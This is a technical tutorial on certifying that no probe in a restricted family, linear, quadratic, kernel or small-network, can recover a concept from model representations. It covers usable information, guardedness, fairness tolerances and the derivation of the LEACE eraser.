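# Certifying that no probe in a restricted family can recover a concept

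## What a certificate against a family of probes claims

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries some piece of information. For example, a language model turns each sentence it processes into long lists of numbers, and a probe might use one such list to guess whether the sentence describes a man or a woman. Good guesses show that the information is there, but bad guesses are much weaker evidence that it is missing, because another probe might have done better. A certificate against a stated family of probes is a proof, or a bound that holds with high probability, that no probe in the family does better than guessing without looking at the numbers.

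People who want a certificate have usually tried to hide something by editing the numbers a model computes, and now need to show that the edit worked. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where hospitals could share the numbers an image model computes from chest X-rays, instead of the X-rays themselves, so that others can train a detector for a collapsed lung. These numbers may also reveal which patients had a chest tube, a fact about past treatment that the hospitals didn't mean to share. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes two other uses: keeping a classifier from relying on gender, and deleting a concept from a language model's activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.

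### Representations, probes and losses

The representation X is the vector of d numbers that a model computes for one input. The concept Z is the labelled property that someone wants to hide or test for. Z usually has only a few possible values, and in this section it has two. A probe f takes X and returns a probability for each value of Z, and f(z | x) is the probability it gives to z when X = x.

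The standard example is the logistic probe. It computes a score s = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a number called the bias, and converts it to a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for one of the two classes. Each choice of w and b gives a different probe. The set of all these probes is a probe family, written V in this literature. People call this one the linear family because the score is a linear function of x, plus a constant. Other families allow products of coordinates, or small neural networks.

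Log loss measures how badly a probe does on one example. It is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.15 bits if that probability was 0.9, exactly 1 bit if it was 0.5, and about 3.3 bits if it was 0.1. A probe's expected loss is the average of this loss over the joint distribution of X and Z.

That number is meaningful only when compared with the trivial loss, which is the lowest expected loss of a predictor that ignores the representation and gives the same probabilities every time. Under log loss, the best such predictor gives the class frequencies, so the trivial loss is the entropy of the labels. This is 1 bit for a concept that splits the data evenly and about 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split. A probe that reaches 0.47 bits on the 90/10 concept has gained nothing from the representation, even if it names the right class nine times in ten.

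### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure of what a restricted family can extract. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) used that measure to define when a representation is guarded within a tolerance.

Xu and colleagues set up a prediction game. An agent has to state probabilities for Z, sometimes after seeing X and sometimes after seeing an empty input, ∅. The agent may use only predictors from the family V. Two quantities describe how well it can do:

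H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f(Z | X) ]

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f(Z | ∅) ]

Here E is the expectation, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the family reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Xu and colleagues call the top one the conditional V-entropy and the bottom one the V-entropy. Usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

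This quantity is how far the best probe in V beats the best guess made without the input. The arrow shows its direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that swapping X and Z generally changes the value, unlike with ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues count a set of predictors V as a family only if it satisfies a condition they call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V ever outputs a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input, including the empty one. Logistic probes meet this condition because one can set the weights to zero and keep the bias.

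The definition breaks without this requirement. Suppose X is +1 or −1 by coin flip, independent of an evenly split Z, and the probe's weight is fixed at 1 so that only its bias can vary. The best such probe has bias 0 and an expected loss of about 1.17 bits, because the fixed weight makes its predictions depend on X, which is noise. Without the input the loss is 1 bit, so usable information would be about −0.17 bits, which makes no sense as an amount of information.

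Non-negativity follows directly from optional ignorance. The predictors that ignore their input are a subset of V, and the lowest loss over a subset cannot be lower than the lowest loss over the whole set, so H_V(Z | X) ≤ H_V(Z).

If V is contained in a larger family U, then H_V(Z) ≥ H_U(Z) and H_V(Z | X) ≥ H_U(Z | X), because U minimizes the loss over more predictors. Usable information is the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X), so it can rise or fall as the family grows. For example, take an evenly split Z and a family that can state only the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, with one member that always gives the correct class 0.99. The family's best average log loss is about 3.3 bits without the input and almost zero with it, so its usable information is about 3.3 bits. Adding the constant prediction 0.5 to the family lowers the loss without the input to 1 bit, and usable information drops to just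 under 1 bit.

From here on, we fix this by requiring V to contain every constant predictor, as Belrose and colleagues do. Then H_V(Z) equals the trivial loss for every such family, so only the second term depends on V, and enlarging a family never reduces its usable information. A certificate against a family therefore also covers every smaller family within it.

The largest family contains all possible predictors. Its best member assigns each label its true probability given x. Any other predictor f has a higher expected log loss, by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a nonnegative measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the true probabilities and those of f. The conditional V-entropy therefore becomes Shannon's conditional entropy, and usable information becomes mutual information, I(X; Z). Every restricted family gives usable information between zero and I(X;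 Z).

A certificate against a restricted family gives up generality in exchange for a guarantee we can prove. Some researchers aim instead for zero mutual information between concept and representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) calls this "perfect nonlinear guardedness", with the further condition that the representation keep as much other information as possible. But mutual information includes information that nobody can use. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an intercepted message in a good cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, though a realistic reader learns almost nothing from it. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, no tractable edit can stop a general nonlinear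 adversary without badly damaging the representation, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

The property to prove is called guardedness. Ravfogel and colleagues say that an edit h ε-guards X with respect to Z over V if I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε, where ε is a tolerance in bits. Belrose and colleagues allow no tolerance. In their definition, a representation guards Z if no predictor in V beats the trivial loss under any loss function in a stated class. If log loss is the only member of that class, this is the same as being ε-guarded for every ε above zero. Below, "guarded" without qualification has this strict sense.

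### An example with four clusters

Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate part of their argument with a drawing of four clusters in the plane, one in each quadrant. In a version simple enough to work by hand, X is equally likely to be any of the four points (+1, +1), (−1, −1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Z is the sign of the product of the coordinates, so Z = +1 for the first two points and Z = −1 for the other two. The classes are equally common, so the trivial loss is 1 bit.

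The average of the two Z = +1 points is (0, 0), and so is the average of the two Z = −1 points. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat the best constant probe if and only if the class means are equal, but this case can also be checked directly. A logistic probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b gives the Z = +1 points the scores b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average to b. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss at two scores is at least the loss at their average. The probe therefore does no better on these two points than if it had given both the score b. The Z = −1 points get b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂, which also average to b, so the same is true for them. Overall, the probe does no better than the constant probe with score b, and no constant probe has a loss below 1 bit, so linear usable information is exactly zero.

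Yet X determines Z completely, since the product of the two coordinates gives the label. The mutual information is therefore one bit. If the family allows x₁x₂ as an extra input, a probe with score c·x₁x₂ has an expected loss of log₂(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.45 bits at c = 1, about 0.01 at c = 5, and tends to zero as c grows. Adding this one input raises the usable information from zero to one bit.

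On the same four points, a linear decision rule can reach 75% accuracy even though no linear probe can extract any usable information from the representation. If everything above the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is called positive, only (+1, +1) is positive, and the rule is right on three of the four points. This is possible because the guarantee concerns log loss and other convex losses of a linear score, and a hard threshold is not convex. If someone stores the rule's output as a new one-number representation, a logistic probe on that number gets about 0.31 bits.

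Computation can thus create usable information where there was none. Xu and colleagues emphasize that usable information, unlike ordinary mutual information, does not obey the data processing inequality, under which no function of X contains more information about Z than X does. A certificate for X therefore does not automatically apply to what others compute from X, which is a problem for someone who wants to hide a concept.

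### Why one probe's failure is not enough

Take any single probe f in V and let L(f) be its expected loss. Since H_V(Z | X) is the lowest loss in the family, L(f) cannot be below it, and so

trivial loss − L(f) ≤ I_V(X → Z).

The information a trained probe extracts is a lower bound on what its family can extract. This bound is informative when the probe does well, but if training ends at the trivial loss, the bound shows only that usable information is at least zero, which was already known.

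The shortfall is L(f) minus the lowest loss in the family, and nobody can tell how large it is from L(f) alone. If a researcher trains a probe with the product term in the four-cluster example but stops too early, at c = 0.1, its loss is 0.93 bits. The probe then appears to recover 0.07 bits of information, when the best probe in the family recovers 1 bit. Checking accuracy would reveal the problem in this case, because the score always has the right sign. In practice the shortfall has ordinary causes, such as too few examples, a badly chosen learning rate, too much regularisation, or an optimiser stuck in a poor spot.

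The same inequality is a problem for a common way of hiding attributes, which is to train an editor against an adversarial classifier until the classifier fails. *PASS* (2025), a paper on protecting private attributes, gives a short proof for the unrestricted case. The information the adversary finds equals the true mutual information minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the adversary's. Reducing the information the adversary finds to zero therefore doesn't limit how much remains, and an attacker with a better classifier can try to recover it.

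Experiments are consistent with the algebra. Xu and colleagues studied features that others would call fair, trained so that one type of neural network could not predict a sensitive attribute. They attacked these features with other types of network on three datasets common in fairness research. The protection mostly held against the type used in training but failed against different ones. More recently, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a suitable nonlinear classifier could partly recover protected attributes even after erasure methods built to resist nonlinear attack, including ones that fine-tune the language model. They propose an eraser that aims to make the representation fully independent of the attribute. But its optimisation is non-convex, and they test the result with trained adversaries, so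 the evidence that it worked is again a set of lower bounds.

Testing on fresh data does not solve the problem either. He and colleagues discuss the audit in which a data holder trains a linear probe on the edited representation and checks that it performs at chance. They note that this result is guaranteed by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, so it is not evidence about anything else. On held-out data the audit does provide evidence, but only about the probe tested.

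*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry without statistics. If a probe responds differently to two inputs, their representations must differ. If it responds identically, they may still differ, because the probe may give different representations the same output. In the four-cluster example, a probe that reads only the first coordinate responds identically to (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which have opposite labels. On this account, a probe can certify absence only where it preserves every distinction in the representation, which few useful probes do.

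A certificate instead needs an upper bound on I_V(X → Z), which means showing that L(f) is at least the trivial loss minus ε for every f in V. Training and testing individual probes cannot establish this, because the linear family alone has infinitely many members. It takes an argument that covers all of them together, such as the convexity argument above, which doesn't require testing any particular pair of weights.

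### Exact and statistical certificates

There are two ways to get such an argument.

An exact certificate is a proof that usable information is zero for a known distribution. It needs a theorem that reduces "every probe in V fails" to a condition on a few statistics of the classes, and it needs those statistics. For linear probes, the condition is that the class means are equal, which is easy to check. No probe has to be trained, and the certificate has no error probability. Usually, though, people have only a labelled sample. They can treat it as a distribution with equal weight on each example (the empirical distribution), but the certificate is then exact only about those examples. Eight draws from the four clusters could easily include three copies of (+1, +1) and one of (−1, −1), which would put the mean of the Z = +1 class at (0.5, 0.5). A linear probe would then recover some information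 about Z from the sample, although it could recover none from the population. Conversely, an eraser can make the class means equal on its fitting sample while a gap remains in the population. He and colleagues say that the guarantee of LEACE, the eraser that Belrose and colleagues derived, holds on the fitting data and not automatically on unseen data.

A statistical certificate is an upper bound on usable information in the population that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the sample. A typical one would be "with probability at least 95%, no probe in V extracts more than 0.05 bits". It requires examples sampled independently from the population of interest, the lowest loss that the family reaches on them, and a limit on how flexible the family is, since a very flexible family can fit chance patterns in the sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, with a margin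 of error that typically shrinks as the sample grows. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness for both a finite dataset and a population, but leave precise guarantees for the finite case to future work.

The certificate must use the true minimum loss on the sample, or a proven lower limit on it. Otherwise, a badly trained probe could be mistaken for the best one. Training a logistic probe is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get trapped in a false minimum, and one can bound how far its loss is from the true minimum. Neural networks normally have no such guarantee, and a small bound computed from a badly trained network certifies nothing.

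## Choosing the probe family, the loss and the tolerance

Before looking at the edited data, a researcher who wants a certificate should choose the probe family, whether to limit the size of the probes' weights, the loss that measures their success, and how large an advantage over guessing is small enough to ignore. If the researcher tries several families and reports only the one that failed to recover the concept, the stated confidence level no longer holds. The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows this order. The user first sets a limit on unfairness and a confidence level, and the method then tests a candidate representation on data that was not used to construct it. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found".

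### Which probes to include

Linear probes are the natural choice when the downstream model will be linear, such as a logistic classifier that a partner hospital trains on shared numbers. They are also the easiest to certify against, because the condition involves only the class means. Quadratic probes can also use products of coordinates, so they would have recovered the concept in the four-cluster example.

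A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two representations are, and a kernel probe scores x by a weighted sum of its similarities to chosen reference points. With the Gaussian kernel, whose value decreases with squared distance, these sums can approximate almost any smooth function. A kernel probe's norm measures roughly how sharply its score can vary, and a kernel ball is the set of probes whose norm is at most B. Small neural networks are closest to what a capable attacker would use, but they are the hardest family to certify.

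A larger family gives a stronger claim but requires the classes to match on more statistics. For a representation of 768 numbers, a certificate against linear probes requires two classes to have the same 768 averages. Quadratic probes add 295,296 variances and covariances. Estimating more statistics takes more data ("Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family" gives the amount), and an edit that equalises more of them tends to destroy more of what the representation was for. Akbari and colleagues measured this loss for their nonlinear eraser by tracking performance on the intended task during erasure. Representations from more capable language models lost less performance, which they attribute to better separation between different kinds of information.

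Kernel families also can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. *LEACE* cites earlier findings that erasers fitted with one kernel do not generalise well to others. Akbari and colleagues add that linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space protects only against linear probes in that space, so an attacker can still exploit nonlinear patterns there.

The right family depends on what will read the representation. Belrose and colleagues argue that a network cannot use a guarded concept if the family is expressive enough relative to the network. A linear certificate is therefore weak evidence that the nonlinear layers of a language model cannot use the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a linear leakage threshold to select its edits, then addresses this weakness by reporting stronger checks, including a small neural network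 trained to recover the concept. These checks are useful, but because they are trained probes, they give only lower bounds on how well the concept can be recovered.

### Whether to limit the weights

If the class means are exactly equal, no linear probe can recover the concept, however large its weights, so the weights need a limit only when the means differ. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with every class-0 example at −0.001 and every class-1 example at +0.001. A logistic probe with weight 10,000 produces scores of −10 and +10 and recovers almost all of the label's 0.693 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the weight can be at most 10, the scores are at most 0.01 in size, and the probe recovers only 0.005 nats.

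The convexity argument used for the four clusters also gives a general bound. Suppose the classes are equally common, the weight vector has length at most B, and the class means are a distance g apart. A probe's average log loss is at least what it would be if every example sat at its class mean, where the two scores differ by at most Bg. The loss is therefore at least ln(1 + e^(−Bg/2)), and usable information is at most Bg/4 nats. In the example, this bound is 10 × 0.002 / 4 = 0.005 nats.

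The limit B on the probe's weights is meaningful only relative to the scale of the released numbers. If a recipient multiplies those numbers by 1,000 before training, a weight of 10 has the same effect as a weight of 10,000 on the original numbers. A certificate with bounded weights should therefore state the scale, for example that each coordinate has unit variance, and justify the limit. Noise or rounding in the released numbers can justify it, since both can hide tiny differences that a huge weight would otherwise amplify. An unbounded family is safer against an attacker who receives exact numbers.

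Kernel probes almost always need a limit on their norm. Akbari and colleagues explain that, without one, it is possible to find very complex functions that show a dependence in a finite sample even when the two variables are independent. A Gaussian-kernel probe of unlimited norm can fit any labelling of any set of distinct points, so a test on a sample would never pass.

Limiting the weights changes how log loss relates to accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a probe that always gives the correct label of a balanced concept a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its log loss is close to that of a trivial predictor. If weights were unlimited, this would not be the best linear probe, because scaling up its weights would drive the loss towards zero. Under a limit, it can be the best. For example, the probe with weight 10 recovers 0.005 nats and is right every time.

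### A linear score that fails under every convex loss and is 90% accurate

On the four clusters, a threshold was right 75% of the time although no linear probe could beat the trivial loss. The mismatch between accuracy and loss can be much larger, even in one dimension. Suppose X is a single number and the classes are equally common. In class 0, X is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. In class 1, X is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both class means are zero, so no linear score beats the trivial loss, whichever convex loss is used.

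The log loss of the score s = x shows why. Nine in ten class-1 examples are at +1, where the loss is 0.31 nats, and the tenth is at −9, where the loss is 9.00 nats. The average is 1.18 nats, well above the trivial 0.69, and class 0 has the same average by symmetry. A smaller weight on x reduces the loss at −9 but also reduces the gain at +1, and the best weight is zero.

Using only the sign of x, and calling positive values class 1, gives the right class 90% of the time. A predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to the class indicated by the sign has a log loss of 0.325 nats, so thresholding and recalibrating recovers about 0.37 of the 0.69 nats available, which is more than half.

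Accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100% even when the class means are equal. Suppose class 1 takes the value +1 with probability 1 − ν and −(1 − ν)/ν with probability ν, and class 0 takes the negatives of these values with the same probabilities. Both classes then have mean 0, and predicting the class from the sign is wrong with probability only ν. Accuracy cannot reach 100%, because a threshold that separated the classes completely would also put their means on opposite sides.

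*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses a distribution of this shape to prove a stronger result. For any convex loss, there are data on which some linear threshold is almost always right while the linear predictor with the lowest convex loss is almost always wrong. Moving the common values in the example from ±1 to ±0.5 gives a mild case of this. The class means become −0.45 for class 1 and +0.45 for class 0, so the best logistic probe has a small negative weight. Its loss is 0.013 nats below the trivial loss, but it classifies only 10% of examples correctly.

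This failure needs outliers that are far away compared with the bulk of the data. An inequality from Ben-David and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose the data are scaled so that every representation has length at most 1, and take a linear score with no bias and weights of length at most B. An example passes if its score is at least 1 on the correct side, and 1/B is called the margin. The hinge loss is zero for examples that pass and rises linearly to at most B + 1 for the others, so if a fraction ν fails, the average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. When the classes are equally common and have equal means, no linear score gets its average hinge loss below the trivial value of 1, so ν is at least 1/(B + 1). The 90% example, divided by 9 to fit the scale, has B = 9 and ν = 0.1, which meets this bound exactly. With a margin of 1/4, at most 80% of examples could pass. A linear certificate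 under convex loss therefore restricts thresholds with a wide margin but barely restricts those with a narrow one.

### Accuracy and ranking as the criterion

Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for accuracy. Under this definition, an edit ε-guards X if the difference between the highest expected accuracy that any probe in V reaches with the representation and the highest that V reaches without it is below ε. In the 90% example the difference is 0.4, although usable information under log loss is zero.

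Requiring a difference of exactly zero is very strict, even for linear probes. With equally common classes, the best linear threshold beats 50% accuracy by half the largest difference, over all hyperplanes, between the shares of the two classes on one side. If that difference is zero for every hyperplane, a theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that the two classes have the same distribution, so the mutual information is also zero. A workable accuracy certificate therefore needs a tolerance above zero. Such a certificate is also harder to compute, because finding the most accurate linear threshold is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note.

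Log loss can be made to track accuracy by restricting what the probes may output. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a discretised log-linear family, whose members compute an ordinary logistic probability but report only δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of one half it falls. With δ below one half and error rate e, the log loss of such a probe is

−ln(1 − δ) + e · ln((1 − δ)/δ),

so the probe with the lowest loss is the one with the fewest errors. For a balanced concept, the family's usable information works out to (½ − e) · ln((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 0.1 the 90% example gives 0.88 nats, which is more than the 0.69 nats in the label. The family lacks the constant prediction of one half, as the family limited to 0.99 and 0.01 did in the previous section, and adding it brings the figure down to the 0.37 nats found above.

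AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is another common criterion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the 90% example, the score x ranks the positive example higher only when both examples take their common values, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. He and colleagues remark that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group means are equal. But when the means are equal in the training data, a linear probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss gives every training example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. An audit that trains a logistic probe and then reports its AUROC would therefore miss the score with an AUROC of 0.81, because it searched for the best probe under log loss.

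Accuracy is the better criterion when a reader will make yes-or-no decisions, and AUROC is better when an attacker will rank people and follow up on those at the top of the list. Accuracy can mislead when the concept is rare. If 10% of patients have a condition and an attacker finds a group where 45% have it, guessing "no" for everyone is still the most accurate rule, so guardedness defined by accuracy would miss this leak. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, avoids this problem.

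### Picking a tolerance from the use

A small number of nats can correspond to a sizeable advantage. For a balanced concept, a rule that is right 55% of the time in each class carries 0.005 nats, and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.020. The previous section's example bound of 0.05 bits is 0.035 nats, which allows 63% accuracy. It helps to set the tolerance by starting from the harm or claim at stake and converting it into the units of the loss.

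A common fairness limit caps the parity gap, the difference between the rates at which a decision rule selects two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the groups are equally common and the representation is ε-guarded in accuracy against linear probes, then a linear yes-or-no classifier has an independence gap of at most 4ε. Their gap adds the differences for "yes" and "no", which are equal, so the parity gap is at most 2ε. A tolerance of 5 accuracy points therefore keeps the selection rates within 10 percentage points of each other.

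For a rich enough family, a limit on information also limits the parity gap. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) shows that limiting the mutual information between representation and group controls the parity of any downstream classifier. When the groups are equally common and the information is ε nats, Pinsker's inequality, which relates divergence to differences in probability, bounds the gap by √(2ε), so 0.005 nats again guarantees a gap of at most 10 points. This bound does not hold for linear usable information, since the 90% example has zero nats of it and a gap of 80 points.

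Luo and colleagues found earlier upper bounds on the parity gap too loose to be practical. They instead use the fact that the gap equals the absolute covariance between decision and group, divided by the variance of the group label, and train an adversary to make this ratio large. Their guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, but training only approximates one, and any shortfall weakens the certificate.

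Some limits concern a ratio of selection rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long advocated an 80% rule, under which there is a sign of disparate impact if a minority group's selection rate is at or below 80% of the majority's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) converts this rule into a limit on balanced error. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, which is exactly at the 80% limit. Guessing "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else is wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, and these average to a balanced error of 45%. In general, if the minority's selection rate is β, the threshold is ½ − β/8. To certify that no decision rule in a family breaks the 80% rule while selecting at least a share β of the minority, one shows that every probe in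 the family has a balanced error above this threshold.

The tolerance shrinks with β, so a data holder has to assume a minimum selection rate for decisions that others will make later. A rule that selects 0.1% of one group and 1% of another has a selection-rate ratio of 0.1 but a balanced error of 49.6%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains a general proof that a balanced error of one half does not rule out disparate impact. When β is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible value.

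The 80% figure is also a policy choice that may lose its official backing. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), in October 2026 the EEOC requested review of a final rule that would withdraw interpretive parts of its selection guidelines, likely including those on identifying adverse impact. Liability for disparate impact would remain because it comes from the Civil Rights Act. An auditor who uses 80% should therefore defend the number on its merits.

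Researchers who erase a concept and find a model's behaviour unchanged may want to conclude that the model did not rely on the concept. The tolerance then has to be smaller than the effect that the leftover information could produce. If a balanced concept can still be predicted from the model's answers with 60% accuracy, the answers carry 0.020 nats about it, and a certificate that allows 0.035 nats cannot rule out that this information came from the edited representation. The probe family must also include the functions that the remaining layers can compute.

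An auditor can express the tolerance as a number of people. In a release of 10,000 records where half have a sensitive attribute, a tolerance of 5 accuracy points permits 500 more correct guesses than chance, and whoever is responsible for the data can judge whether that is acceptable. He et al. instead use a relative threshold, checking that leakage from their eraser stays within a pre-set margin of leakage from LEACE. This is a fair way to compare two erasers, but in their chest X-ray data an attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, so a release can be within the margin and still leak.

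The sample limits all these choices, because nobody can certify a tolerance smaller than the sampling error. Luo and colleagues note that their method may have to return no solution when the tolerance, the permitted failure probability and the dataset are all very small. The remedy is to collect more data or use a smaller probe family, since loosening the tolerance after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

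### Which condition certifies which choice

In this table, g is the distance between the class means, B is the limit on the weights, and the mean embedding of a class is the average of its kernel feature vectors.

| Family | Loss | Condition or bound | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any weights | Every convex loss | Equal class means | "Linear probes: equal class means and closed-form erasure" |
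| Linear, weights at most B | Log loss, balanced classes | At most Bg/4 nats | "Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family" |
| Linear with a threshold | Accuracy, balanced classes | Identical class distributions for zero tolerance; otherwise a sample bound | "Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family" |
| Quadratic, any weights | Every convex loss | Equal means and equal covariances | "Quadratic probes: equal means and equal covariances" |
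| Kernel ball | Every convex loss | Equal mean embeddings | "Kernel probes: equal mean embeddings" |
| Small network, bounded weights | Log loss | A sample bound, plus a proven lower limit on the sample loss | "Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family"; "Testing an eraser on new data and checking the computation" |

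## Linear probes: equal class means and closed-form erasure

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can recover a concept if and only if the class means are equal, so checking the means is enough to certify this. They also derived LEACE, the smallest affine edit that makes the means equal. An affine edit multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant.

### Five ways to state the condition

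Suppose Z has k classes, each with positive probability. Write Z as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. A linear predictor turns x into k scores, η(x) = b + Ax, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. The loss can be any nonnegative function that is convex in the scores. Belrose and colleagues show that the following statements are equivalent:

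1. X linearly guards Z: under every convex loss, no other representation is harder for the best linear predictor.
2. No linear predictor beats the trivial loss under any convex loss.
3. Every class has the same mean, so E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for all j.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z.
5. Every linear score has the same average in every class, a property that fairness researchers call statistical parity.

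If a representation is always zero, a linear predictor gives constant scores, so its best loss is the trivial loss. No representation can have a higher best loss, because constant predictors are always available. A representation is therefore among the hardest exactly when no linear predictor beats the trivial loss on it.

The link between means and covariances is an identity:

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

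Class j has positive probability, so the covariance between coordinate i and the indicator for class j is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean in that coordinate. With two classes, the covariance vector is p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, where p is the share of one class.

Equal class means imply statistical parity for linear scores because the average of a linear score over a class is the score of the class mean. Conversely, each coordinate of X is a linear score, so if parity holds for all linear scores, the class means are equal. This parity is for average scores, and yes-or-no decisions can still differ between classes, as in the 90% example of the previous section.

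### Equal means are enough

The proof generalises the convexity argument for the four clusters. Take any linear predictor and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class j this gives

E[L(η(X), j) | Z = j] ≥ L(b + A·E[X | Z = j], j).

The right-hand side is the loss on a single example at the class mean. If all class means equal E[X], it becomes L(b + A·E[X], j), the loss on class j of a predictor that always outputs the scores b + A·E[X]. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant predictor, whose loss is at least the trivial loss.

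The proof does not depend on the shape of the class distributions or how the probe's weights were found, so the result also covers regularised and badly trained probes.

### Equal means are necessary

The other direction needs only log loss. Exponentiating the k scores and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities q_1, …, q_k. The derivative of log loss with respect to score j is then q_j − Z_j.

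Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant one. The best constant predictor sets q_j = P(Z = j), which is what the first-order condition for the biases requires. Since this predictor is also the best linear predictor, the expected loss must have zero slope there with respect to every weight. For the weights that feed score j, the slope is

E[(q_j − Z_j) X] = P(Z = j) · (E[X] − E[X | Z = j]),

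and this is zero only if class j has the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues prove the step for a wider group of losses. These have bounded derivatives, and the slope for an incorrect class's score is never zero and doesn't depend on which other class is correct.

When two equally common classes have means a distance g apart, the loss initially falls by g/4 nats per unit of weight. This matches the bound of Bg/4 in the previous section, so that bound is nearly exact for small weights.

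The converse fails for some convex losses, such as hinge loss. Suppose 90% of examples are in class 1, and X is +1 with probability 0.6 in class 1 and 0.4 in class 0, and −1 otherwise. Class 1 is more likely whatever the value of X, so the best predictor under hinge loss always gives class 1 a score of 1 and achieves only the trivial loss of 0.2. But the class means are 0.2 and −0.2, and a logistic probe reduces cross-entropy by about 0.007 nats. An audit that trains only support vector machines, which use hinge loss, could therefore find nothing even though the representation is not guarded.

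### Which affine maps guard

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix. Let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix, whose entries are the covariances Cov(X_i, Z_j). Adding a constant does not change a covariance, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ.

The edited representation is guarded if and only if P Σ_XZ = 0, meaning that P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Each column points from the overall mean towards one class mean. The columns add up to zero because the entries of a one-hot vector add up to 1, so at most k − 1 of the k columns are linearly independent. An eraser therefore has to remove one direction for a two-class concept and at most 17 for an 18-class concept.

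Many matrices satisfy the condition, including P = 0, which erases everything. A weighted sum of guarding matrices also guards, and so does a guarding map followed by any affine map. A nonlinear step can undo the guarding, as thresholding the four clusters showed.

For some concepts, P = 0 is the only solution. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's representation of raw medical data with a representation of the features clinicians use. In a synthetic example, each representation has four coordinates, and the matching coordinates have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The cross-covariance has four independent columns, so an exact eraser must discard all four raw coordinates, including the two that are only weakly correlated with the clinicians' features. Tello Ayala and colleagues instead remove only directions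 whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold. This can keep the two weakly correlated raw coordinates, but the matching clinician coordinates then remain linearly predictable, so the result is not guarded.

### Deriving LEACE

LEACE chooses P and b to minimise the mean squared edit, E‖r(X) − X‖², subject to P Σ_XZ = 0. Computing the solution takes five steps.

1. Centre: subtract the overall mean E[X] from x.
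2. Whiten: multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X, so that all coordinates have variance 1 and no correlation with each other.
3. Project: find the part of the whitened vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of W Σ_XZ. Call this projection matrix Q.
4. Unwhiten: multiply that part by the inverse of W to return to the original coordinates.
5. Subtract: take the result away from the original x.

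In one line,

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X]).

If X is constant along some directions, its covariance matrix has no inverse, so W uses a pseudoinverse. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and the eraser leaves X unchanged along those directions.

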